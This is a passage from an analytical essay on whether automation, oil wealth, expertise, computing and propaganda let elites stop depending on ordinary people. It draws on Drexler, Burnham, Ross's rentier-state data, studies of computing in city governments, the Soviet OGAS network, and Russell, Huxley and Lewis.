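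Drexler argued that states could "discard" people. He wrote that most people are workers, future workers or adults raising future workers, and that most workers make, move or grow things. A state with replicating assemblers would not need that work. Advanced AI could replace engineers, scientists, administrators and even leaders, so a state with intelligent robots could prosper without any particular person and, in principle, without anyone.

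Drexler thought the outcome would depend on whether the state already existed to serve its people. A democratic government would merely stop needing people as officials and taxpayers, and some of the results might be welcome. Exploitative states, however, had kept people alive because human labour was "the necessary foundation of power" and because genocide was expensive and hard to organise. Twentieth-century totalitarian states had killed millions of their own citizens despite both obstacles, and technology would remove them. Drexler concluded that an oppressive state must not be the first to develop these technologies.

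The killings support Drexler's argument less than he thought. Stalin's government starved peasants whose grain it needed, and the Nazis worked prisoners to death during a severe labour shortage. If the need for labour did not protect these people, the end of that need may change less than Drexler supposed. His assemblers would also make food and housing extremely cheap, so a ruler would save little by killing people who did no work. A ruler might still kill them because he feared a revolt or wanted their land.

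His hope for democracies has a different weakness, because it assumes that the character of the state won't change. If governments serve their people partly because they need them, a democracy that stops needing them may gradually stop serving them. Mark Gubrud allowed for this in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He expected assemblers and advanced AI to end wage labour and leave city populations without work or hope of advancement. He thought democracies would settle the welfare of former workers through mass politics, provided that inequality had not already undermined democracy. Undemocratic states, or industrialists with "feudal concentrations of wealth", might deport their "surplus" populations, kill them, or rule them as wards.

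Gubrud also wrote that nobody was close to building an assembler, and in 2026 this is still true. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler's tools would be too large and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that living cells already build large molecules precisely, though that does not show that anyone can build a general-purpose assembler. The invisible surveillance devices, the machines that alter brains and the factories that multiply overnight all depend on assemblers. Ordinary computers can already do the listening, and replacing engineers and administrators depends on AI instead. Ordinary robots could also replace people who make, move and grow things, but these robots need mines, factories and repair crews, so a state would need many workers for much longer than it would with assemblers.

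### From Kaczynski to *Wired*

The same argument reached many more readers in September 1995, when *The Washington Post* printed Theodore Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, had killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. He had promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published the manifesto.

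In one passage, Kaczynski supposes that machines can do all work better than people, and that people keep control of the machines. A tiny elite would then control the large systems, and everyone else would be a useless burden. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A more humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out, or look after them and give them hobbies, which in his view would reduce them to domestic animals. He offers no evidence that an elite would do any of this. But the last case adds to Drexler's account, because people whom a kind elite looks after still have no way to make that care continue.

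The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and argued against giving up technology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read it there before noticing that Kaczynski had written it. He quoted it in his April 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders, and one of the bombs had badly injured his friend David Gelernter, but he thought the reasoning in the passage had some merit.

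Joy mainly feared the opposite. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) quotes his warning of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", who might release something that copied itself. Brown and Duguid replied that Joy had followed the technology and ignored the society around it. In 1940 a physicist had predicted household nuclear power and a world without classes or nations. In the late 1990s genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable, until consumers, farmers and regulators resisted. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up in other crops.

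That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. It is a weaker reply to Kaczynski's passage, because the protesters succeeded by using the leverage that he supposes people have lost. They had leverage over a seed company because it needs farmers to plant its seed and people to eat the crop, but an elite whose machines supplied everything it wanted would not need customers.

### States that live on oil

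No country has replaced its workers with machines, but some governments get most of their money from oil, which takes few workers to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely more on rents (income from owning something valuable) than on taxing their people's work. If the dependence argument is right, such governments should be less accountable than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each country from 0 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic) and compared the score with its fuel exports as a share of the economy five years earlier, controlling for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and the country's earlier score. A one-standard-deviation increase in fuel exports, about 14% of the economy, was associated with a score 0.49 points lower.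 For a country as dependent on oil as Angola or Kuwait, the estimated difference was about 1.5 points. Controlling for whether a country was in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa shrank the estimate by about 40%, but it remained statistically significant.

Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the argument about labour, since farming employs many more people per dollar of exports. But crop money also goes mostly to private owners, while oil money goes mostly to the state, and Ross's comparison cannot show which difference matters.

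Taxes seem to explain part of oil's effect on democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue by taxing incomes, profits and goods were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 17%. Allowing for military spending reduced it by 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

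Ross noted that large oil discoveries had done no discernible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. All three had strong elected governments before the oil money became important, as Drexler's condition requires. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Part of that gap comes from the form of the equation, so the Norwegian case is better evidence than the model.

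Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that no researcher has measured. One solution is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross did this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer significant. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons with data going back as far as 1800 and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to sustain autocracy. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on such resources had benefited or been unaffected, and that the other eight might have suffered.

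Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries without comparing them with countries that had no oil, and that little oil was produced for most of the two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the oil or forced better terms on the companies.

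From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold. The effect also appeared when they compared each country with itself over time. The timing supports the dependence argument, because oil money, rather than oil in the ground, should free a ruler. But many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Eastern Europe, where the withdrawal of Soviet support mattered more than a lack of oil.

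Other results are less favourable. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and rights. Thad Dunning's research, summarised in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Oil money probably helped many autocracies survive after 1980, but it does not reliably produce them.

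Oil is an imperfect stand-in for automation, but recent writers on gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse" also compare the two. Gulf monarchies have mostly given their citizens jobs, subsidies and free services, though not much power. None has discarded its citizens as Drexler feared, but all still need people as soldiers and officials.

Oil states also need oil workers, who can be very powerful because there are so few of them. In the autumn of 1978, workers in Iran's oil industry went on strike against the Shah. By the end of December the country had stopped exporting oil, and in January the Shah left Iran. A state that relied on machines would face the same danger from the people who ran them, unless the machines could run and repair themselves.

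## Whether experts and managers would become the ruling class

Some writers thought that if a society could not live without complicated machinery that only engineers or managers understood, those people might go beyond striking and end up governing it. On this view, technology makes an elite depend so heavily on one small group that the group takes over, rather than freeing the elite from the people it needs.

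A ruling class of experts might also be harder to hold to account than the one it replaced, because few people can tell whether an engineer has planned the electricity grid badly, while most can tell that a king has lost a war.

### Saint-Simon, Veblen and the Technocrats

In 1819 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon asked his readers to imagine that France had lost its 3,000 best scientists, artists, bankers, farmers and craftsmen. He thought the country would need at least a generation to recover. Then he asked them to imagine that France had instead lost 30,000 other people, including the royal family, the ministers, the bishops and the richest landowners. He thought the French would be sad, because they were kind, but that others could easily fill the empty places. The authorities prosecuted Saint-Simon for insulting the royal family, and a jury acquitted him.

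Saint-Simon wanted the useful people to govern. He proposed a parliament in which engineers and artists would plan public works, scientists would examine the plans, and leading industrialists would carry them out. But his example concerns who deserves power and doesn't predict who will get it. In 1819 France already depended on the 3,000 leading scientists, artists and artisans in the example, yet the 30,000 nobles, officials, clergy and rich landowners still ruled. Weber likewise remarked that slaves did not rule the economies that needed them.

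In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described how engineers could take control of industry from its owners. He argued that owners deliberately held back production to keep prices high, while engineers kept the mines, railways and factories working together. He thought that if the technical specialists, a tiny fraction of 1% of the population, stopped work, industry would soon halt, and they could then run it themselves through a "soviet of technicians". Veblen told the owners that they had nothing to fear "just yet", because engineers were loyal to their employers and the public would not have supported a takeover.

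The engineers never tried Veblen's plan, which required them to act together. An engineer who hoped to become a vice-president had good reason not to join.

The Technocracy movement hoped that an economic collapse would put technical experts in power, which a strike had not done. In late 1932, during the Depression, newspapers reported on a survey of energy and industry that Howard Scott and his associates were conducting at Columbia University. Scott claimed that machines had made a price-based economy unworkable. His movement wanted technical directors to replace politicians across North America, energy certificates to replace money, and adults to work 16 hours a week.

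The excitement lasted only a few months. In January 1933 reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering qualifications, and Columbia ended its connection with him. By then voters had already elected Franklin Roosevelt, a lawyer rather than an engineer, to repair the economy. Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., still attracted thousands of members in the 1930s, but it never held political power.

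### Government by savants

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had objected to such schemes half a century earlier. In *God and the State*, written in 1871, he imagined an academy of the best scientists, all devoted to truth, with the power to make a country's laws. He argued that because science is never complete, the laws would force people to live by an unfinished theory. People would also have to obey laws they could not understand, simply because the academy had made them.

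Bakunin also thought that power would corrupt the scientists. They would soon care less about science than about staying in office, so they would keep everyone else ignorant and in need of their guidance. This would entrench them, much as secrecy protected Weber's officials.

Bakunin accepted expertise and wrote that he deferred to the bootmaker on boots. But he chose which experts to consult, compared their answers and made up his own mind, which he could do only because they had no power to force him to obey. In the 1870s he predicted that Karl Marx's followers would create a state run by a new class of real and pretended scholars. The prediction was a good one, since the Soviet Union's small ruling group justified its power by claiming to understand the science of history, although few of its members were scientists.

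The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that experts would weaken politicians without ruling in their place. In a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society* (1964), he used the word "technique" for all methods that people adopt for their efficiency, including those of administration and propaganda. He argued that once experts have found the most efficient method, a politician can do little but approve it. The experts have little choice either, since they too adopt whatever works best, and each understands only one speciality.

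Ellul's argument works best when experts agree and everyone knows what the method is for, but experts often disagree. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Other scientists, including Edward Teller, wanted to build it. President Harry Truman sided with Teller in January 1950, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. A politician who can choose between experts and remove the ones he dislikes still has a good deal of power over them.

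In his farewell address in January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower warned that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Research had become expensive, and teams with computers and government contracts were replacing the lone inventor. He also warned of the opposite danger, that the government might come to dominate the country's scholars through its funding.

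There is more evidence for the second danger. By the mid-1960s the federal government was paying for about two-thirds of American research and development. In 1973 President Richard Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, some of whose members had publicly opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner and missile defence. He could hardly have done so if scientists had captured the government.

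### Burnham's managerial revolution

James Burnham thought that Veblen had chosen the wrong experts. Engineers and chemists, he wrote, are only very skilled workers. The people who would rule were the ones who organised everybody else's work. The argument of Burnham (1941), in *The Managerial Revolution*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The ruling class is the group that controls access to factories, mines, railways and other means of production, and takes a privileged share of what they produce.
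2. Modern production involves so many specialised tasks that it cannot continue unless somebody coordinates them.
3. Capitalists used to do this themselves, but they have increasingly left it to hired managers.
4. Groups that control production eventually take a larger share of its output, so the managers will become privileged as well as powerful.
5. The state will take over the main industries, and the capitalists will lose their property.
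6. The managers will control the state, and through it the industries, without personally owning any of them.

Burnham used an imaginary car company to show whom he meant by managers. Its production managers bring together the materials, machines and workers. Its executives set prices and look for profit. Financiers merge it with other companies or manipulate its shares, and ordinary stockholders collect dividends. The price a car sells for and the interest rate on the company's loans don't affect how well the car runs. Burnham concluded that the company could make cars without financiers or stockholders, but not without production managers.

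Technology had also widened the gap between managers and workers. Burnham wrote that a mechanic had needed years of training a century earlier, but by 1941 a new worker could take a full place on an assembly line after a couple of weeks. Coordinating the line, however, had become a specialised job. In terms of the dependence argument, machines had made workers easier to replace and managers harder.

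Burnham took his evidence on control from *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. By his account, they found that managers who owned little stock controlled 65% of the 200 largest American corporations outside banking. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control. Burnham thought the phrase made no sense. He argued that someone who cannot keep anyone out of their house does not really own it, and that the people who control a company will sooner or later own it in practice.

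Burnham did not think that managers were plotting to take over, or that they would do the fighting themselves. He compared them to the merchants of fifteenth-century Florence and Augsburg, who had looked like mere suppliers to the dukes but whose loans, within a century, were helping to decide who became emperor or pope. Those merchants had built up their wealth inside feudal society, and he thought managers were gaining control inside capitalist society in the same way. Workers controlled almost nothing, so he expected no workers' state. He dated the shift to managerial rule from the First World War and expected it to take about fifty years at most. He thought it had gone furthest in the Soviet Union, followed by Nazi Germany, and he saw Roosevelt's New Deal as a primitive version.

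The weak point is the inference that managers will hold power because production needs them. Burnham himself said that production needs managers, but not necessarily the current ones. A ruler who can shoot one manager and appoint another still needs management, but does not depend on any particular manager. Managers could not protect their own lives in the Soviet Union, which Burnham thought was the country closest to managerial rule. Stalin's government put engineers on trial for sabotage in 1928 and 1930, and it arrested and shot many factory directors in 1937 and 1938 despite the damage to industry.

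Burnham's defenders can reply that party bosses were managers too. *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later*, a 2024 reassessment in Global Policy, describes the Soviet ruling class in his theory as managers and party functionaries together. But if "managers" includes party bosses, it covers almost anyone who runs anything, and the theory no longer predicts that technical knowledge will bring power.

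By the mid-1960s, when Burnham's fifty years ended, private companies still dominated the American economy. From the 1980s, many governments sold off the industries they owned. In Russia, the sales of the early 1990s left managers and employees with majority stakes in most of the companies sold. That supports Burnham's claim that control leads to ownership, but it happened through private property, which he had expected to disappear. The pay of American chief executives rose from about 20 times that of a typical worker in 1965 to well over 200 times in the 2020s. These chief executives are mostly the kind Burnham thought industry could do without, not the production managers he expected to replace them.

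### Orwell on predicting that the winner will keep winning

Orwell agreed with much of Burnham's theory. In his 1946 essay on Burnham, he wrote that society had almost certainly been drifting towards oligarchy for fifty years. Industry and finance had become more concentrated, individual shareholders mattered less, and one-party police states had replaced many parliaments. He thought Burnham's theory explained the Soviet Union better than any other theory did. He considered it secondary whether the new rulers were called managers, bureaucrats or politicians.

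Orwell objected to Burnham's forecasts. In 1940 Burnham took a German victory almost for granted and said that Germany would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain. Germany attacked in June 1941. When German troops reached the suburbs of Moscow, Burnham wrote as if the Soviet Union were already breaking up. Early in 1944, soon after the Soviet Union and Japan signed a new treaty, he predicted that they would join forces against the United States. In the winter of 1944, with the Soviet army advancing fast, he wrote that it was close to conquering all of Eurasia.

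Orwell observed that in each forecast Burnham was "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening". He blamed this on the worship of power, which makes whoever is winning seem invincible and makes people expect change to be faster and more complete than it is. He suspected that Burnham's theory appealed to scientists, teachers, journalists and officials who wanted more power for people like themselves.

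Orwell admitted that these mistakes did not disprove the theory, and its admirers' motives don't disprove it either. Germany's defeat gave him a better argument. Burnham had treated dictatorship as efficient, but Hitler attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting and the United States was preparing to fight. Orwell thought that countries where the public has no say are the most likely to make such large mistakes. By 1942 Burnham had partly conceded the point, writing that freedom of speech might have saved Germany from some of its errors.

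Orwell was not consistent either. In October 1945 he feared that atomic weapons would produce slave empires as stable as those of antiquity. Seven months later he wrote that such an empire would not last, because slavery was no longer a stable basis for society, and that the Soviet government would either become democratic or perish. The Soviet government lasted another 45 years. Orwell also accepted that there was a drift toward oligarchy, but it did not continue smoothly, since Italy, Japan and West Germany were all democracies by 1950. His criticism applies to anyone who concludes that a technology will always help rulers because it is helping them now.

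### Computers in 42 city halls

Researchers began to test such claims in the 1970s, when local governments were buying computers. If technical knowledge brings power, officials who understood computers should have gained influence over those who did not. Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The interests served by technological reform*, looked for this effect in 1976 data from 42 American cities with more than 50,000 people.

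In some American cities an elected mayor runs the administration, while in others an elected council hires a professional city manager to run it. By the 1970s many cities also had planners who used statistics and computer models to forecast things such as population growth.

Kraemer and Dutton set out five rival hypotheses. The bureaucratic hypothesis was that top managers would gain, because computers would help them watch their subordinates and back up their recommendations. The technocratic hypothesis was that planners would gain, because they understood the machines. The old-style politics hypothesis was that mayors and councils would gain, because they had formal authority over the computers and could use them to win votes. The pluralist hypothesis was that all these officials would share the gains. The reinforcement hypothesis, now usually called the reinforcement thesis, was that computers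 would strengthen whoever already controlled the city, whether that was a mayor, a manager or a set of independent departments.

Officials in each city filled in questionnaires, and six investigators made field visits that averaged three person-weeks per city. The investigators used interviews and records to write a case history of how computing had affected each city government. Two investigators then normally scored whether computing had increased, reduced or not changed the influence of each kind of official. If they disagreed, they went back to the case history.

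Officials used computers less than the theories assumed. The researchers distinguished data banks, which held facts about a city's people and economy, from operational systems, which tracked matters such as spending and staff workloads. Each kind of official generally used data banks in only about 10% of cities. Managers used operational systems more, generally relying on them in about half the cities to monitor departments, make decisions and support their positions.

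Even so, the investigators judged that computing had changed the influence of at least one official in about 80% of the cities. Planners and managers each gained influence in about 27% of cities, mayors in 19%, and department heads in 18%. Only city councils lost influence more often than they gained it, with losses in 20% of cities and gains in 5%.

These results count against the technocratic hypothesis. Planners used data banks more than anyone else did, yet they gained no influence in nearly three-quarters of the cities. The gains were spread widely across the cities as a whole, but this does not establish the pluralist view, because computers could still have helped only whoever was in charge of each city. Suppose mayors run five cities, managers run five others, and computers always help whoever is in charge. Mayors and managers would each gain in half of the ten cities, which would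 look like sharing even though they never both gained in the same city.

The researchers therefore checked whether officials in the same city tended to gain influence together, as the pluralist hypothesis requires, and found that they did not. The gains depended on how each city was governed. Computing tended to help the mayor in cities with a strong mayor, and the manager in cities where the council had hired one. In larger cities, whose departments already had more independence, influence moved from the manager to the planners and departments. Managers were also less likely to gain where mayors and councils had a large say in decisions about computers. For these reasons Kraemer and Dutton chose the reinforcement thesis.

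This evidence is reasonable but not strong. Twenty-seven per cent of 42 cities is only about 11, so the comparisons between types of city rest on few cases. The investigators visited once and had to judge how influence had changed over several years. They reported that some official gained in 54% of cities and some official lost in 27%. If those two figures add up to the 80% of cities with any change, almost no city had both a winner and a loser, even though the researchers defined a power shift as one person's gain at another's expense.

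In an earlier survey, published in *Technology and Urban Management*, Dutton and Kraemer (1977) found support for the idea that computing shifted power to top managers. In 1975 they sent questionnaires to 403 cities and 310 counties, asking chief executives and the heads of computer departments what they thought computers had done. Their later study is the better guide because the investigators in the 42 cities could compare several people's accounts.

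More importantly for questions about elites, the study of 42 cities compared officials with one another, not the government with the public. Computers might have strengthened every official against the residents without changing the balance among officials, and the investigators' scores would not have shown it. The councils' losses are the nearest thing to evidence on this. A council can dismiss its city manager, but if it knows much less than the manager, it is as weak as Weber's badly informed parliament.

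### What local governments bought

In *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, Kling and Kraemer (1981) examined what over 700 city and county governments used their computers for. If these governments mainly wanted to serve citizens, they should have chosen programs that offered people services and choices. If computing was reinforcing the power of those who already held it, they should have chosen programs for administration and for control over staff and the public.

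Kraemer and Kling (1985) give a fuller account of this research in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*. They listed 264 programs that at least one local government had used, and sorted them by whether they served the public directly or supported administration, and by how much control they involved. A system that sends fire engines to fires serves the public with little control, while one that finds drivers with unpaid traffic fines involves a lot of control.

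About 19% of the 264 programs were low-control services to the public, but these made up only about 12% of the programs that governments had adopted. Around 60% of the adopted programs that dealt directly with the public were controlling. The share of low-control services also varied with who ran the computers. It was 7.6% in the 142 cities where the finance department ran them and 10.3% in the 59 cities with an independent computer centre that served every department.

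Kraemer and Kling concluded that computing reinforced what local governments already did, but this does not prove that officials gained at citizens' expense. Accounts and payrolls were the easiest to computerise in 1975 and saved money quickly. Many residents also wanted efficient government and more policing, and the researchers accepted that the programs served these interests. Their figures show a bias in how governments chose to use computers, but the researchers did not measure whether residents found it harder to challenge officials or vote them out.

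### The Soviet network that ministries did not want

The reinforcement thesis also implies that officials will try to stop a technology that threatens them. The 42 American cities provide little evidence of this, because all of them had already bought computers. The historian Benjamin Peters describes a clearer case, in the Soviet Union, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, proposed linking computers in factories and government offices to manage the national economy. According to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, never supported the plan. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov took up the idea in 1962 and developed it into the All-State Automated System (OGAS). It would have joined tens of thousands of computer centres so that planners could follow and adjust the work of factories across the country in real time.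 Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, as Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* notes. His proposal resembled the system that Armer's experts designed for an imaginary KGB in 1971.

An aide to President John F. Kennedy warned in October 1962 that computers might run whole Soviet industries by 1970, and that if the United States kept neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". Gerovitch (2008) quotes the memo in an article on why the Soviet Union never built a nationwide computer network.

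Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, on 1 October 1970. The two most powerful men in the government, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were away. According to BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, objected that computers could already turn the lights in hen houses on and off and that nobody needed a national network of them. The Calvert Journal reports that he pushed through a counterproposal under which important production centres could have computers, but not a network linking them, and the planning bureaucracy would stay as it was.

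Ministries had good reasons to prefer this. A ministry's power depended partly on knowing things about its industries that others did not. Factory managers understated what they could produce to get easier targets, and a network that reported directly to Moscow might have exposed them. The finance ministry also had a rival, the Central Statistical Administration, which might have ended up running the network. Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) quotes Peters's conclusion that the project failed because of entrenched corruption and conflicts of interest, not backward technology.

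Not everyone accepts that explanation. Gerovitch notes that Western analysts had pointed to technical obstacles, and Soviet computers and telephone lines were unreliable. Even a working network would have depended on figures from managers who had reasons to lie. In Hutchings's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Peters himself does not think the failure was inevitable. The Politburo might have approved the plan if Brezhnev and Kosygin had been in the room.

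Glushkov's network would have given the Politburo, the country's formal rulers, a better view of the economy, but it threatened the people one level below them, who stopped it. Prussian officials similarly ignored Frederick the Great's decrees on serfdom. So if technology strengthens those in control, as the reinforcement thesis predicts, "those in control" must mean the people who can decide how an organisation uses the technology, who are not always the people at the top.

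The experts fared worst. Glushkov knew more about the proposed network than anyone in the Politburo, but he needed the Politburo's money and the ministries' cooperation. *A lost cyber utopia* quotes Gerovitch, who wrote that the Soviet cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined". During the 1970s the ministries installed many computer systems of their own, which often could not exchange data with one another, and used them to run their industries much as before.

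### Where new elites come from

Alan Westin, who had warned about databanks in the 1960s, looked for evidence that computer experts were taking over American federal, state and local agencies. Kraemer and Dutton quote him as finding not "the slightest sign" that information specialists were displacing the established managers. China is the best modern example of rule by engineers. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, which runs the country, had trained as engineers, but they had spent decades rising through the Communist Party, which chose them. Later committees had fewer engineers, and the party stayed in power.

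New technology has nonetheless produced new elites, such as Burnham's merchants and the factory owners of nineteenth-century Britain. Bill Gates was a student when he helped to found Microsoft in 1975, and within twenty years he was the richest person in the world. These people built new organisations that they controlled, rather than taking over existing ones because they understood the machinery. The researchers who studied city halls could not have found such people, because they studied only existing governments. The reinforcement thesis, which Philip Agre later extended in a model of how the internet amplifies existing forces, concerns organisations that adopt a technology, so it does not rule out newcomers.

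A technology is more likely to protect the existing elite where the government can stop outsiders from building independent organisations or take control of those that grow. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, that of Ant, the payments company he controlled. Ma did not appear in public again until January.

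## Propaganda, prediction and conditioning

Hume thought that rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a government that can halt a company's share sale needs most people to accept its right to do so. If Hume was right, a ruler who could manufacture opinion would have little to fear from the public and would need fewer spies and soldiers.

Writers have imagined elites keeping power through conditioning, prediction or persuasion. Conditioning shapes people from childhood so that they want what their rulers want. Prediction lets a government work out how people will react to a policy or message before it chooses one. Persuasion changes the minds of adults who already have opinions. Conditioning would help a ruler most if it worked, but researchers have measured the effects of persuasion much better.

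### Russell's two kinds of school

In *The Scientific Outlook*, first published in 1931, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1949) thought that anyone who wanted to understand belief should study advertisers, because they find out whether people will back a belief with money. He proposed an experiment in which one company would sell an excellent soap by listing its ingredients and quoting eminent chemists, while another would sell a terrible soap by calling it the best and showing portraits of Hollywood beauties. Russell doubted that anybody would expect the good soap to sell better.

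Russell also thought that newspapers, cinema and radio were making opinions more uniform. A foreign correspondent costs the same whether a newspaper has ten thousand readers or a million, so large papers drive out small ones, and a few owners decide what most readers know. During Britain's General Strike of 1926, when radio was almost the only source of news, the government used it to state its own case and conceal the strikers' case. Reaching listeners did not guarantee convincing them, however. In the remote village where Russell listened, everyone laughed when a pompous voice introduced the home secretary.

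Russell then imagined a world government of experts with two kinds of school. Most children would learn to be docile, punctual and contented, and would get only the book-learning they needed. Future rulers would study science, endure physical hardship and practise commanding younger children. These students could argue with their teachers, but not about the value of science or the division between rulers and workers. If a worker's child proved as clever as the rulers but stayed loyal to old friends, the rulers would regretfully kill the child.

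Russell feared that science would make governments so strong that they "need not consider outside opinion". But the rulers would still need able colleagues, who could not be too tame, so censors would listen to the rulers' private conversations through microphones. Orwell later gave telescreens to Party members for much the same reason. Russell expected the joyless rulers to become cruel and the system to collapse, unless drugs made everyone willing to bear it. In a 1952 book, he returned to the question of how long such a government could last.

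A reviewer in The Spectator (1931) objected that no existing form of education or eugenics could produce such an elite, and that Russell was preaching rather than predicting. Russell's scientific evidence was thin. It came largely from Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs and from the American psychologist John B. Watson, who boasted that he could train any healthy infant for any profession but admitted that he was going beyond his facts.

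Later research suggests that schools can change political beliefs, though much less than Russell imagined. Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues compared about 2,000 Peking University students who had used the old or the new books. Those who had used the new books trusted the government more and were more sceptical of free markets. But East Germany's government ran the schools for forty years, and many of the people who marched against it in 1989 had been educated only in those schools.

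### Huxley's contented subjects

In the World State of Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), technicians grow embryos in bottles and stunt those that will become the lower castes. Nurses show babies books and flowers, then frighten them with loud noises and electric shocks so that they will avoid these objects for life. Recorded voices repeat slogans to sleeping children. Adults have secure jobs, casual sex and soma, a drug that removes unhappiness without a hangover. The rulers rarely need force, because nearly everyone enjoys the life the state designed for them.

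After reading *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Huxley wrote to Orwell in October 1949 that rulers would find infant conditioning and drugs more efficient than clubs and prisons. In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), he argued that his predictions were coming true much sooner than he had expected. He discussed tranquillisers, teaching during sleep, and subliminal messages, which appear on a screen too briefly for viewers to notice.

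Some of his examples are no longer credible. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that subliminal messages in a cinema had raised sales of popcorn by 57.5% and Coca-Cola by 18.1%. In 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little data to show anything. Charles Simon and William Emmons had already found in the 1950s that people remembered almost none of the facts played to them overnight while their brain waves showed they were asleep.

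Huxley's claim that contented people will not look for reasons to rebel has better support. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software to bypass China's internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news. But when the researchers also offered students modest rewards for a few months for answering quizzes about foreign news, many kept reading it after the rewards stopped, and they became more critical of the government. Their earlier indifference had helped to protect the government from criticism.

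### Lewis on power over later generations

C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others. Aeroplanes let people fly, but their owners can refuse to carry others, and bomber pilots can use them to kill. Contraception gives living people power over later generations, because it lets them decide who will be born.

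Lewis observed that each generation shapes the next but also rejects part of what it inherits. He then imagined a generation that could design the bodies and minds of its descendants as it pleased. Later generations would be weaker, however good their machines, because their ancestors would have chosen their traits and desires. A few hundred planners, rather than the whole of the powerful generation, would make these choices for billions of people.

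Lewis thought that earlier teachers had been less dangerous because they were bound by the moral rules they taught. He argued that planners who could produce any conscience they liked could not consult conscience to decide which kind to produce, so they would follow their strongest impulse. This argument is doubtful, because the planners would still have grown up with values of their own and could keep them even after understanding where they came from.

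Lewis's point about time is harder to answer, because people who are not yet born cannot remove a government for educating them badly, as voters can. Still, the planners' choices would last only if the conditioning were nearly perfect. Suppose 90% of the people who hold the planned values pass them on to the next generation, and nobody who loses them gets them back. After ten generations, only about 35% would hold them. If 99% passed them on, the share would be about 90%. A government could correct the drift by conditioning each new generation itself, but it would then depend on living teachers, whose own values might have drifted.

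### Dubarle's governing machine

A government may be able to predict people even if it cannot redesign them. The French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle discussed this in his review of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948 (reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal*, 2021). Triclot points out in *La machine à gouverner* (2010) that hardly any true computers existed at the time. But anti-aircraft guns already used machines to predict where a pilot who knew he was under fire would fly next.

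Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. It would collect information on production, markets and other matters, estimate how people would probably react to each policy, and recommend the best one. He compared politics to a game in which the state would be the best-informed player. Everyone else would have to cooperate with its plan or face ruin, and the state would not need violence. For example, a government that knew in September which factories would strike in November could stockpile their products and settle early with half the workers.

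Dubarle also saw that this might fail because people, unlike chess pieces, can change the rules of the game. If workers learn that the government expects a strike in November, they can strike in October. The Gallup poll had just wrongly predicted that Harry Truman would lose the 1948 election. Dubarle thought predictions would stay accurate only if most people understood too little to react to them, or willingly left decisions to one or a few leaders. A ruler who relied on predictions would therefore have a reason to keep the public ignorant or obedient.

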